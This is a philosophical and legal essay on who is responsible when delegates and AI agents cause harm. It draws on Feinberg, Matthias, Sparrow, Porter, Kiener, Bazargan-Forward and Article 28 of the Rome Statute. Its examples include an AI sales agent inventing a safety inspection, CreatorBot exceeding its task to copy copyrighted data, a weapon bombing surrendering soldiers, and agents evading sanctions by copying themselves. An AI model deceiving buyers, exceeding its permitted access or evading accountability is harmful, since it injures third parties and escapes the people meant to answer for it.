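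The salesman's lie would stand out both as a voluntary act and as a breach of a rule. An AI agent's lie might stand out too, even if software makes no voluntary choices, because some of the researchers Summers cites count a machine's malfunction, such as a car engine breaking down, as a breach of a norm. People might therefore name the agent's message as the cause of the buyer's loss, but their explanation of the loss wouldn't show that the owner or the developer is free of responsibility. Some psychologists suspect that people first decide whom to blame and then call that person the cause. If so, such judgements are poor evidence about who deserves the blame.

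### Why a free choice may release nobody

In "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1966), Feinberg rejected Hart and Honoré's principle and argued that one person can cause another's voluntary act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies his argument to *R v Wallace* (2018). A woman poured acid over her former partner as he slept, intending to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. He spent six months in an induced coma and woke to constant pain and worsening disability. When doctors ruled out any improvement, he moved to Belgium and asked for euthanasia. Doctors there confirmed that he was of sound mind and that his request was voluntary and well considered, then gave him a lethal injection.

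His choice was about as deliberate and informed as a choice can be, but the Court of Appeal held that a jury could find that his attacker had caused his death. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, not of murder.

Feinberg compared causing another person's act to pulling a trigger. If a slight pull is enough, that person's own character explains most of the act. If it takes extreme suffering, the act also belongs to whoever caused the suffering. Feinberg concluded that the more "expectable" an act is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection.

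A salesman who lies to every customer needs very little prompting, so his character explains most of what he does. This lessens the responsibility of an owner who knew nothing about his habits, but not of one who hired him because of them. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that people who knowingly exploit someone's weakness remain responsible, however little prompting that person needed.

Defenders of the principle can reply that responsibility has to stop somewhere. In the Stanford entry's example, a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive is not responsible for a murder that the resulting child later commits. But Feinberg's test gives the same result, because nobody could have expected the murder, so the limit doesn't have to come from the murderer's freedom.

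Michael Zimmerman argued in "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985) that a second person's free act does not reduce the first person's responsibility simply by coming between that person and the harm. Suppose the owner hints to the salesman that a lie would be welcome and then goes home. What the owner knew, wanted and did is settled before the salesman acts, so it would be odd if the owner deserved less blame when the salesman lies freely than when he lies because he is too timid to refuse. The salesman's freedom affects how much blame he deserves, but it is hard to see why it should reduce the owner's.

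One could answer that the owner is to blame only for the hint, and the salesman for the lie. Blomberg (2023) considers this kind of case in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*. Many people would accept that someone can be blameworthy for another's free act by bringing it about. But nobody can be guilty simply because another person had bad motives, so the owner can be guilty through indifference to the truth but not through the salesman's greed.

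Some of the principle's appeal probably comes from treating responsibility as a fixed amount, so that whatever the salesman bears must come off the owner's share. Gardner calls this the "displacement" view and tests it on a customer who is too squeamish to kill and pays someone else to do it. The killer contributes exactly as much to the death as he would if nobody had hired him. Gardner suggests that accomplices and the people they help are both responsible through what they cause, with the accomplice contributing indirectly. Tort law now largely ignores the difference between direct and indirect contribution unless the later act is extraordinary. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Company* (1970), young offenders in the government's custody chose to damage some yachts, but their choice did not protect the government because it was rather predictable.

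These arguments defeat the claim that a free choice always ends an earlier person's responsibility. An owner who gives an ordinary instruction to a salesman with a clean record is still not to blame if the salesman commits fraud. But that is because the owner had no reason to expect a false answer, and the owner would be just as blameless if the salesman had given one by mistake.

### Speaking for someone and being used by someone

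A delegate's act can also count as the principal's because of the delegate's role. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig calls this proxy agency. When a company's spokesperson announces a merger, the company has announced it, because people have given the spokesperson the status of speaking for it. The announcement is still the company's even though the spokesperson freely chooses the words, because the role exists so that somebody can choose them.

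A broker who signs a contract in the owner's name has a similar status, so his signature means that the owner has sold the heaters. His statement about the inspection may count as the owner's too. But his status doesn't transfer his knowledge or intentions to the owner, so the false statement can count as the owner's even though the owner didn't lie.

Someone can also act through a person who isn't responsible at all. An adult who sends a six-year-old into a shop to take a watch has stolen it. Criminal lawyers call the child an innocent agent. According to Gardner, the law treats people who have been drugged, hypnotised or deceived by someone else much like a spring-gun or a man-trap. If the government had tricked the young offenders into thinking they were supposed to wreck the yachts, it would have been directly responsible for the damage even in criminal law.

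The six-year-old may have made several choices, such as which watch to take and when to run, but none of them releases the adult. A delegate can therefore have wide discretion, and use it cleverly, without shifting any responsibility. According to Glanville Williams, a scholar of English criminal law who defended Hart and Honoré's approach, a later person replaces the earlier one "as the responsible actor" only if he is old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing and free from pressure that the earlier person created.

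### Whether an AI agent's choice is an intervening act

The AI agent that wrote to the buyer chose freely in the limited sense that nobody threatened it and it did not panic. But its developer trained it to follow instructions and pursue users' goals, which makes it less like an independent adult and more like someone under a strong duty to obey. Models do refuse some requests, but training shapes those refusals too. Upbringing also shapes people's choices, and many philosophers think people can still be free, so the influence of training does not by itself rule out freedom.

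The choice could also count as deliberate if the standard is low enough. The agent may have planned to reassure the buyer as a step towards the sale, which looks like using a situation as an opportunity. Hart and Honoré required only that in 1985. Their earlier version would require that the agent intended the buyer's loss, which is much less clear.

Whether the choice was informed depends on what happened before the agent wrote the message. Suppose the log shows that the agent searched the owner's files, recorded that it had found no inspection certificate, and then wrote that an inspector had passed the heaters. In that case, it had the relevant information as fully as software can. If it generated a plausible answer without searching, it lacked that information.

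The other two conditions fit an AI agent worst. The agent was working towards the owner's goal, not exploiting the sale for a project of its own. It was also following instructions from the owner and perhaps the deployer, with tendencies that the developer gave it, so it is hard to regard it as having intervened independently and changed the course of events.

Even an AI agent that met all these conditions could not take over anyone's responsibility, because it can't yet be blamed, sued or punished. If its choice released the people behind it anyway, a principle meant to decide which of two people is responsible would leave a responsibility gap, with no one to hold responsible.

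Innocent agency seems a better fit, and *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes AI as the "quintessential" innocent agent. The comparison works well if the owner deliberately uses the software to lie to the buyer. But the doctrine makes someone the author of a crime only if that person meant to do wrong through the innocent agent, so it doesn't cover an owner who only wanted to sell some heaters. Unless someone at the deployer or the developer wanted buyers deceived, the doctrine makes no one guilty of the lie.

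### The harm as a risk that the developer created

Mukherjee and Chang therefore also use an argument that doesn't require anyone to have wanted the harm. In their example, a user asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other agents, called ScraperBots, that copy large amounts of copyrighted research. The developer designed CreatorBot to gather data as fast as possible and gave legal checks a lower priority. The developer's own tests had shown that the system treated illegal copying as the most efficient method, and the only safeguard was a simple list of blocked websites.

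Neither the user nor the developer asked for the copying, but Mukherjee and Chang argue that CreatorBot's decision to launch the ScraperBots is "the very materialization of the risk the developer created", not an intervening cause. They rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement* on physical and emotional harm, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made someone's conduct wrongful. A later act within those risks does not end the liability. For example, leaving a loaded gun in a playground is wrong because a child might decide to fire it, so the person who left it there remains liable if a child does.

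The argument holds even if the AI agent made a choice. It applies equally to a human delegate, since an owner who keeps a known liar on the sales floor creates the risk that the salesman will lie, even if the salesman does so freely. The argument does require that the developer acted wrongly, and the CreatorBot example includes ample evidence of that. The buyer of the heaters would need comparable evidence, such as tests in which the agent lied to hesitant customers and a decision to release it anyway.

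A user's conduct can change who is responsible. Someone who asks CreatorBot for an ordinary report bears little responsibility, especially if the product never shows that it has launched other agents. Someone who tells it to bypass a competitor's access restrictions has made a choice that may count as an intervening cause, although a developer with weak safeguards may still share the liability. An intervening act can therefore release the developer only if it is a person's act rather than the AI agent's.

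Mukherjee and Chang accept that a developer is not at fault for behaviour that no reasonable developer could have predicted, unless weak safeguards made it possible. They keep this exception narrow by treating a harm as foreseeable if the risk appeared in the system's own logs. But if the AI agent's lie falls within the exception, and the owner and the deployer were also careful, nobody is at fault for the deception that cost the buyer $10,000.

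## The view that no one may be responsible for what an AI agent chose

Suppose the shop owner gave an ordinary instruction, the marketplace set the AI agent up sensibly, and the developer tested it thoroughly without catching it in a lie. The agent still invented the inspector, and each of them can say that the idea was not theirs. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is to blame. Their argument for a responsibility gap runs roughly as follows:

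1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The owner, the deployer and the developer lacked that control and foresight when the agent wrote the false message.
3. The agent itself can't bear blame.
4. So no one is to blame for the message.
5. Yet the message is the kind of wrong for which someone ought to be to blame.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but without it there is no responsibility gap. For example, nobody is to blame for a hailstorm, but people don't see this as a gap in responsibility.

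### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. In one of his examples, someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For complicated machines, the operating manual replaces this common knowledge. It describes what the machine will do, which lets the operator control it, and an operator who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results.

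No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that caused the fall, and the programmers can say that their method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower makes an executive miss an important meeting by leaving them waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the average wait will eventually settle at the lowest possible level, yet have had no way to predict this one.

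Such systems learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. Their makers can't tell what a neural network has learned by reading its internal numbers, so they have to infer it from tests. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for what they couldn't control, but he didn't think society would give up these machines. He wanted morality and law to find a new way of dealing with the gap. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

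His argument only partly fits today's AI agents. A language model usually does most of its learning before release, so the developer can test the same model that will later write to buyers, which the maker of the lift couldn't do. But no developer can test every conversation, or predict a lie by inspecting the model's parameters.

### A weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should stand trial for a war crime that a weapon had decided to commit. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken the target, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

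If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, whoever sends it into battle takes that risk. And if the weapon really learns and chooses, Sparrow added, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, since officers who order artillery fire answer for shells that land off target. But unlike a shell, the weapon picks its targets, and the more it does so, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.

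The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. On Sparrow's account, punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and the suffering must be real enough that we would owe the machine something if we had punished it wrongly. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would no longer spare anyone's life.

Sparrow held that someone must be able to answer for each killing in a just war, because otherwise we treat the enemy "like vermin". He concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. That conclusion is harder to extend to shopkeeping, because a ban on all tools that might cause a loss that was no one's fault would rule out many of them.

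### Enough of a choice to release people, too little to carry blame

The argument works only if the machine's choice is real enough to excuse the people around it (premise 2), but not so real that the machine becomes responsible, which would make premise 3 false. Champagne (2025) calls this a "worst-of-both-worlds combination", in which robots "decide like human adults yet do not feel like human adults".

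Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that anything can be in this position, because a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or isn't. If it is, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and reprogramming it might be a serious wrong. If it isn't, the people who built and used it are responsible for the harm they knew, or should have known, they were contributing to. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other malfunction.

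Sparrow had already described a middle position, with child soldiers as his example. They can make plans and kill the wrong person, but they don't understand the full moral weight of what they do, and it would be wrong to punish them as adults. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) describe the same position in more general terms in *Artificial agents*. A minimal agent has beliefs and aims and can act on them, while a moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on those. *Artificial agents* treats today's autonomous machines, for the most part, as minimal agents.

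The combination is therefore coherent, but it doesn't release anyone from responsibility. A commander who hands rifles to children is to blame for doing so, even if he can't tell which of them will shoot whom. Sparrow assumed that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. This is a version of the claim that a free choice is an intervening act, and it is doubtful even when the agent is an adult.

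Matthias's version is stronger because it barely depends on the machine making a choice. He also described a Mars vehicle that a technician steers by radio. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The vehicle decided nothing, yet nobody is to blame, because nobody had enough control. If lack of control is what excuses people, responsibility for the AI agent's lie about the heaters depends on what the owner, the deployer and the developer could have known and done, not on whether the agent "really" chose to lie.

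### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Nobody foresaw the sentence about the inspector, but people rarely foresee a harm in such detail. Premise 2 is false if foreseeing the kind of harm is enough. A developer that knows its sales agents sometimes make up reassuring facts can foresee that kind of harm, even though it can't tell which buyer they will lie to.

Matthias rejected this reply. He wrote that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance doesn't guarantee that a lift will make no errors, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible for an error. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but he treated that as separate from responsibility for the executive's lost half-hour. The two are separate, but the failure to warn may be the only thing for which anyone is responsible.

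Someone who is too drunk to control what they do can still be to blame for the harm they cause, because they could have prevented it while sober. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame. Their earlier paper, *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023), applied the idea to designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators. They argue that when a machine causes harm, either some of these people are indirectly to blame or the harm calls for no blame. They conclude that there are no responsibility gaps.

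This comes close to settling the question by definition. If no one can be found responsible, it follows that blame was never appropriate, which premise 5 denies. Someone who feels that a lie is different from a hailstorm will want a further reason, and the idea of a minimal agent provides one. If the software can't recognise that deceiving people is wrong, its message is more like a malfunction than a betrayal, however human it sounds.

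Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more concerned with "control gaps", where an agent can cause harm but lacks the moral control that should accompany that power. The shop's agent can tell any buyer anything, and nobody can rely on it to recognize what is wrong with a false safety claim. They argue that people have a duty to close such gaps, for example through human control or safety engineering. A developer or deployer that neglects this duty can be at fault before any buyer loses money.

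Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, also disputes premise 2, but his objection is about control. He argues that commanders have some control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm because they can at least decide whether to send it out, just as the owner could have decided to sell the heaters in person.

### Tracing the harm back to the decision to delegate

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that sometimes nobody could foresee or control what a system did, but rejects premise 1. In one of her examples, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car when a small child runs into the road. Dappled sunlight keeps the sensors from detecting the child for a few seconds. When the car signals Jacinta to take over, she has too little time, and the car hits the child.

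Porter's principal-proxy principle treats the system as a proxy and traces responsibility back to the people who decided to delegate to it. She uses "principal" more broadly than agency lawyers do, to include both Jacinta, who delegated the driving that day, and the people who designed the system, set its limits and approved it for that purpose. The injury is attributable to all of them, meaning that it gives others a basis for judging them morally.

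They aren't blameworthy just because the injury is attributed to them. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they considered only how likely and severe the harm was and left out moral values, or if their purpose in using the system didn't justify the risk to other people. An owner who used an untested agent to deal with buyers, just to save an afternoon's work, could be to blame without having foreseen any lie. But an owner might well be blameless if they chose a well-tested agent because the shop's salesmen kept lying.

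The drunk is to blame for what he does because he could have foreseen, while sober, what drink might make him do. Porter also traces responsibility back to an earlier decision when nobody foresaw the harm, and then the only thing to criticise in that decision may be the risk involved. If the risk was worth taking, her account implies that the harm is attributable to several people but none of them is to blame. Matthias and Sparrow were looking for more than that, though the child's mother would at least know whom to ask about the harm.

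### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024) holds in *AI and Responsibility* that being someone the mother can ask is already a form of moral responsibility, and that it doesn't require the control and foresight in premise 1. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to shrug and say that the death had nothing to do with him, and the parents are entitled to hear from him how it happened. Kiener holds that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. A careful person can meet both conditions through bad luck, and then it may be enough to answer briefly that they did their best and it went wrong for reasons beyond their control.

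On this view, many people are responsible for an AI system's harms. Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, the car accelerates, and the tyres slide. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, and so must any testers, regulators, designers and consultants who contributed to it. People who contributed only a little may have a weaker duty to answer for the crash, but they still have one.

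Kiener admits that in practice nobody can call everyone to account, and that singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

Defenders of the gap can reply that they were talking about blame, and that nobody in Kiener's example deserves any. Kiener answers that once people reliably explain themselves to those they have harmed, it is unclear why we would also need someone to blame when nobody was at fault. This is a good answer to Sparrow, who thought grieving relatives were entitled to know who was responsible and why. It helps the buyer of the heaters less, because sincere explanations from the owner, the marketplace and the developer would still leave the buyer $10,000 short.

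Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we understand the agency of AI systems. One is the problem of many hands, where a harm has so many contributors that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The other is collective agency, the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group.

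The lie could easily be a case of many hands, since the owner, the marketplace and the developer may each have contributed a little to it. The comparison undermines the idea that intelligent machines have broken our concept of responsibility, since committees and large companies produced such cases long before software existed. It doesn't show that anyone is to blame, though, so the argument's conclusion could still be true.

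### Volunteering for blame, and living without it

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This tries to prevent the gap by agreement, without disputing the premises behind it. It also partly answers Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly, because the officer would have consented.

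One objection is that saying "I take responsibility" doesn't make someone responsible. Kiener, who has defended the idea of taking responsibility, now argues that the volunteer was already answerable, along with many other people, and that stepping forward makes it fair to single that person out. But a scheme that relies on volunteers will work badly where it matters most, because the companies facing the largest claims have the least reason to step forward.

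John Danaher questions premise 5 in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022). Some choices are tragic because every option leaves someone with a legitimate complaint, as when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator. Danaher argues that handing some of these decisions to machines can spare people a heavy moral burden, so a responsibility gap may sometimes be welcome. The owner of the heaters cannot rely on this argument, because the agent could have told the buyer the truth without wronging anyone. A gap in such a case mainly benefits people who prefer not to know how their software makes sales.

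### Whether the AI agent could be responsible

Premise 3 would be false if AI agents could bear responsibility themselves. The philosopher Christian List took this possibility seriously in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), comparing AI systems with companies, states and other group agents. We already hold companies responsible although they are not human, and List sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't be a moral agent too.

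Group agents can reach decisions that none of their members support, which is one reason to treat them as agents in their own right. Suppose three directors agree to sell a heater only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and vote on each point separately. Each director votes against a different point, so each point passes by two votes to one. The company sells the heater, although every director thinks it shouldn't.

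If the heater injures someone and all the directors have good excuses, it seems implausible that nobody is to blame. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain, the philosopher David Copp concluded from cases like this that the group itself must be a moral agent. The same reasoning would make the AI agent responsible whenever the people around it have excuses. But wanting someone to blame can't give software the ability to recognise moral reasons. A company can at least recognise them through its members, who can read a complaint or object at a meeting. People design and maintain autonomous machines, but none of them takes part in the machine's decisions and could object to them.

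List's claim is about what is possible, and current systems probably don't meet the criteria for moral agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) judges it unlikely that any AI technology meets them. Porter agrees about the systems of 2021, but thinks later ones might learn to act out of genuine regard for others. They could then bear a small share of the responsibility alongside the people who delegated to them.

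The law could hold AI systems responsible without settling any of this. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines, designed to avoid the question of whether they have minds. Courts would still have to decide what to do to a machine that had broken the law. If punishment requires suffering, as Sparrow thought, a company can't be punished either, except through the people who own and run it. Courts fine companies anyway, and the fines work because companies have money and act to avoid losing it.

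In 2026 President Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. According to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari responded by asking what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Most AI agents have no money of their own. A handful of US states, by contrast with Milei, have bills to bar AI from legal personhood.

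*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests remedying the lack of money with a "digital peculium", named after the property that a Roman master allowed a slave to manage. The law could require AI agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. The buyer of the heaters could then recover the $10,000 without proving that anyone was careless. However, the owner or the developer would probably have to provide the capital, so the scheme would mostly make people pay in advance.

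Sanctions would also need a stable target. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes an indebted company and opens another. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that the law has to establish which AI system did the harm before anyone can hold it accountable. What looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models.

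### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Tort law currently treats AI systems as objects that can cause harm but can't be responsible for it, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares them in this respect to dogs. Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, have turned the comparison into a "canine agentic framework", which sorts AI agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. "Domesticated" means roughly that some person or organisation controls the agent and can be held accountable for it. The examples below come from Weinstock's interview in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

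| | An accountable owner exists | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: an AI system that the military uses | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The scheme draws on medieval English law. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that this law regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian or a pit bull can sue the owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue.

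Weinstock says people find it hard to believe in AI wolves, since somebody must have launched every agent or the agent that made it. He describes two ways they could arise. A task might pass through thousands of layers of agents, until nobody can connect the harm to any principal. Or someone might start an agent and forget about it, so that it carries on like a stray dog after its task has ended. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers a third, in which the principal dies and the agent keeps working.

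Some of these wolves may have owners. A paper by Boddy and colleagues develops the framework further, and its abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), distinguishes agents whose principal is hidden from agents that have none. An agent with a hidden principal still has an owner, like a dog that bites someone and runs off, and the difficulty is proving who that owner is. Farrar's real-life example of the wolf scenario is the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, but the agents that broke in came from OpenAI, which is easy to identify.

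Boddy and colleagues propose a "digital collar" for agents with owners, which would show what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a collar. Agents with no identifiable principal could incorporate, and would need assets or insurance before they could use the open network. According to the paper, some would probably choose to incorporate to gain access. Weinstock compares this to the story that wolves first became tame by waiting at the edge of villages for food.

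The agent in the stock sale has an owner, so the framework classes it as a Pomeranian, or perhaps as a pit bull if it controls a lot of money. The buyer therefore knows whom to sue, but not whether the suit would succeed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the UK's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species strictly liable for the harm it does. If AI agents counted as a dangerous species, the owner would be liable for the agent's lie. But if liability depended on the owner's knowing that this agent was dangerous, the owner would have a good defence if it had never lied before. The careful owner with whom the gap argument began might then escape liability despite being identifiable.

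The framework also gives people a reason to abandon their agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that owners are responsible for harm done by their animals, but nobody is responsible for harm done by feral ones. An owner who expected a large claim could therefore gain by removing every traceable link to the agent. Animal law discourages this by making abandonment a crime, and the protocol tries to do something similar in software by keeping a named person attached to each agent after its principal dies. Abandoning an agent is also a human decision, usually made by someone with some idea of what the agent can do. That person can be to blame even if nobody could have predicted whom the agent would harm.

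## The view that each party answers for its own part: command responsibility and divided agency

Someone who abandons a dangerous AI agent is to blame for abandoning it, even if its developer is also to blame for making it dangerous. On this view, each party to any delegated task likewise answers for its own part.

Michael Zimmerman denied that a second person's free choice by itself reduces the first person's blame. In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), he argued that the same holds when people contribute to a harm side by side. Suppose the shop has two owners, and each privately tells the salesman to invent an inspection, unaware that the other has too. Either instruction alone would have been enough. If blame were a fixed amount divided between them, each owner would deserve half as much as if the other had kept quiet, even though each did the same thing for the same reason.

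The case is harder if the salesman would have lied only if both owners asked him to. Zimmerman thought this made no difference, because every action depends partly on circumstances for its effect. One could object that each owner supplied only part of what moved the salesman, and so is a little less responsible for the lie. But that reduction would depend on how much the owner contributed, not on the other owner's guilt. It would be the same if the second request had been an automatic email that reached the salesman by mistake and through nobody's fault.

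A delegate's discretion can therefore affect a principal's responsibility by changing what the principal contributed or could expect.

### Deciding for someone else to act

In *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability* (2022), the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward separates agency into deciding what to do and doing it. He argues that two people can divide these roles between them, with a "deliberator" who decides and an "executor" who acts.

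In the main example of *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg 2024), an athlete called Contender hires Goon to maim Victim, her rival for an Olympic medal. Goon promises to do it and does. Blomberg explains that the promise gives Goon a "protected reason", which is a reason to maim Victim backed by a second reason to disregard most of the considerations against it, which are now Contender's job to weigh.

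An order has the same structure. A soldier told to take a hill isn't supposed to reconsider whether the hill is worth taking. In the book's chapter *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor*, Bazargan-Forward (2022) argues that agreements and requests also confer protected reasons, even though a request doesn't bind anyone.

Contender is accountable for the assault itself on the ordinary ground that she brought it about by hiring Goon. Her authority over Goon adds only accountability for the assault's purpose, which was to win her a medal. Goon may not know this purpose. To learn why she was hurt, Victim has to turn to Contender.

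Purposes can also count against the executor. In another of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a firm's owner wants to promote men over women, and a manager promotes a deserving man purely on merit. Bazargan-Forward holds that the promotion still has the owner's sexist purpose, and that the manager is accountable for it.

The theory works better for acts the principal asked for than for means the delegate chose. The salesman promised to sell the heaters, so the owner's reason for selling becomes the purpose of the sale. If the owner secretly wanted to get rid of heaters he knew were dangerous, the sale had that purpose even if the salesman thought they were safe. But the salesman never promised to lie, and the owner gave him no protected reason to. He deliberated for himself about what to tell the buyer, so on this theory the decision to deceive was his.

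### Luck and purposes that cause nothing

Bazargan-Forward thinks that a deliberator's authority can make her accountable for things she did not cause. He illustrates this with Mastermind, who advertises for someone to kill a politician and offers very little money. An assassin accepts, but only because she has already agreed to kill the same politician for a client who pays far more. She forgets about Mastermind, then carries out the killing as planned. Bazargan-Forward holds Mastermind accountable for the murder because the assassin's promise to him was still in force and she did what she had promised.

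Bernstein, in *Reasons and Luck*, objects that this separates responsibility from causation. Mastermind's offer made no difference to the politician's death, so many people would say he is guilty only of an attempt, and lucky that the murder he wanted took place without him. Philosophers call this moral luck, where something outside a person's control affects what they are responsible for. Bazargan-Forward accepts that his verdict is controversial because it leaves no room for moral luck.

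Bernstein supports the point with a case involving two masterminds. The first pays Suzy to kill the politician, and the second independently pays Billy to do the same. Suzy's bullet kills him, and Billy's passes through the space where he had been standing. If the second mastermind is accountable for the death, a great many people will be accountable for harms they had no part in. If he isn't, Bazargan-Forward needs a way to distinguish him from the Mastermind whose offer the assassin forgot, and Bazargan-Forward has already said that a causal link isn't necessary.

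She also worries about the executor's bad luck in having a bad principal. She imagines Sangheeta, who joins a sexist firm to change it. The firm wants to promote a few women to avoid looking sexist, and Sangheeta promotes them because they are well qualified. It would be strange to hold Sangheeta accountable for the firm's motives when she is working against them.

Blomberg supports Bernstein's main objection with a variation on the Olympic case. Suppose Goon forgets his promise and maims a stranger for insulting him in the street, not realising she is the woman he was hired to attack. Contender's ambitions don't explain why Goon did it, so they can't be the purpose of what he did. Blomberg concludes that authority-based accountability is a special case of being responsible for what one causes, and this seems right. Anyone who wants to blame Mastermind can blame him for placing the advertisement.

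Blomberg's version also extends more easily to software. An AI agent can't make a promise in Bazargan-Forward's sense, so it is doubtful that anyone can give it a protected reason. But Blomberg points out that someone who phones a friend to wake him gives the buzzing of the friend's phone a purpose just by causing it. In the same way, the owner can give the AI agent's emails the purpose of selling heaters. That makes the owner answerable for the emails' purpose, but not for a lie that he neither wanted nor had reason to expect.

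### What Article 28 requires of a superior

A principal can also be responsible for doing nothing about what a delegate does. Command responsibility, a doctrine of international criminal law, holds military commanders and other superiors criminally responsible when they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The superior need not have ordered the crimes or wanted them. Unlike an employer's vicarious liability, the doctrine requires some fault on the superior's part.

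Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets out two versions.

| | Military commanders | Civilian superiors |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Effective command or authority, and control, over the forces that committed the crimes | Effective authority and control over the subordinates who committed them |
| **Knowledge** | Knew of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |
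| **Connection with the superior's work** | No separate requirement | The crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control |
| **Failure** | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities | The same |

In both versions, someone under the superior's control must have committed a crime that the ICC can try, such as a war crime. That crime must be "a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly.

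The two versions differ most in the knowledge they require. A military commander who never asked for reports from the front may be guilty because he should have asked, while a civilian superior must have had the information and disregarded it. If the heater sale came under Article 28, an owner who put two letters about invented inspections in a drawer would meet the civilian standard, but one who never gave customers an address to complain to would probably meet only the military standard.

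The difference arises partly because commanders lead armed people trained to use force, and can discipline them through courts-martial. A civilian manager can usually only dismiss someone, and has less authority over what they do after work. A factory director might answer for the mistreatment of forced labourers in the factory, but not for what the staff do with a militia at weekends.

### Yamashita's army

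General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944, less than two weeks before US forces landed. Over the following months Japanese troops killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. After Japan surrendered, a US military commission of five generals, none of them a lawyer, tried him for failing to control his men.

The charge did not allege that Yamashita had ordered the killings or had known about them. He argued in his defence that American attacks had wrecked his communications, and that he had no practical control over the naval troops who did much of the killing in Manila. The prosecution argued that crimes on this scale could have happened only if he had permitted or secretly ordered them. The commission sentenced him to death.

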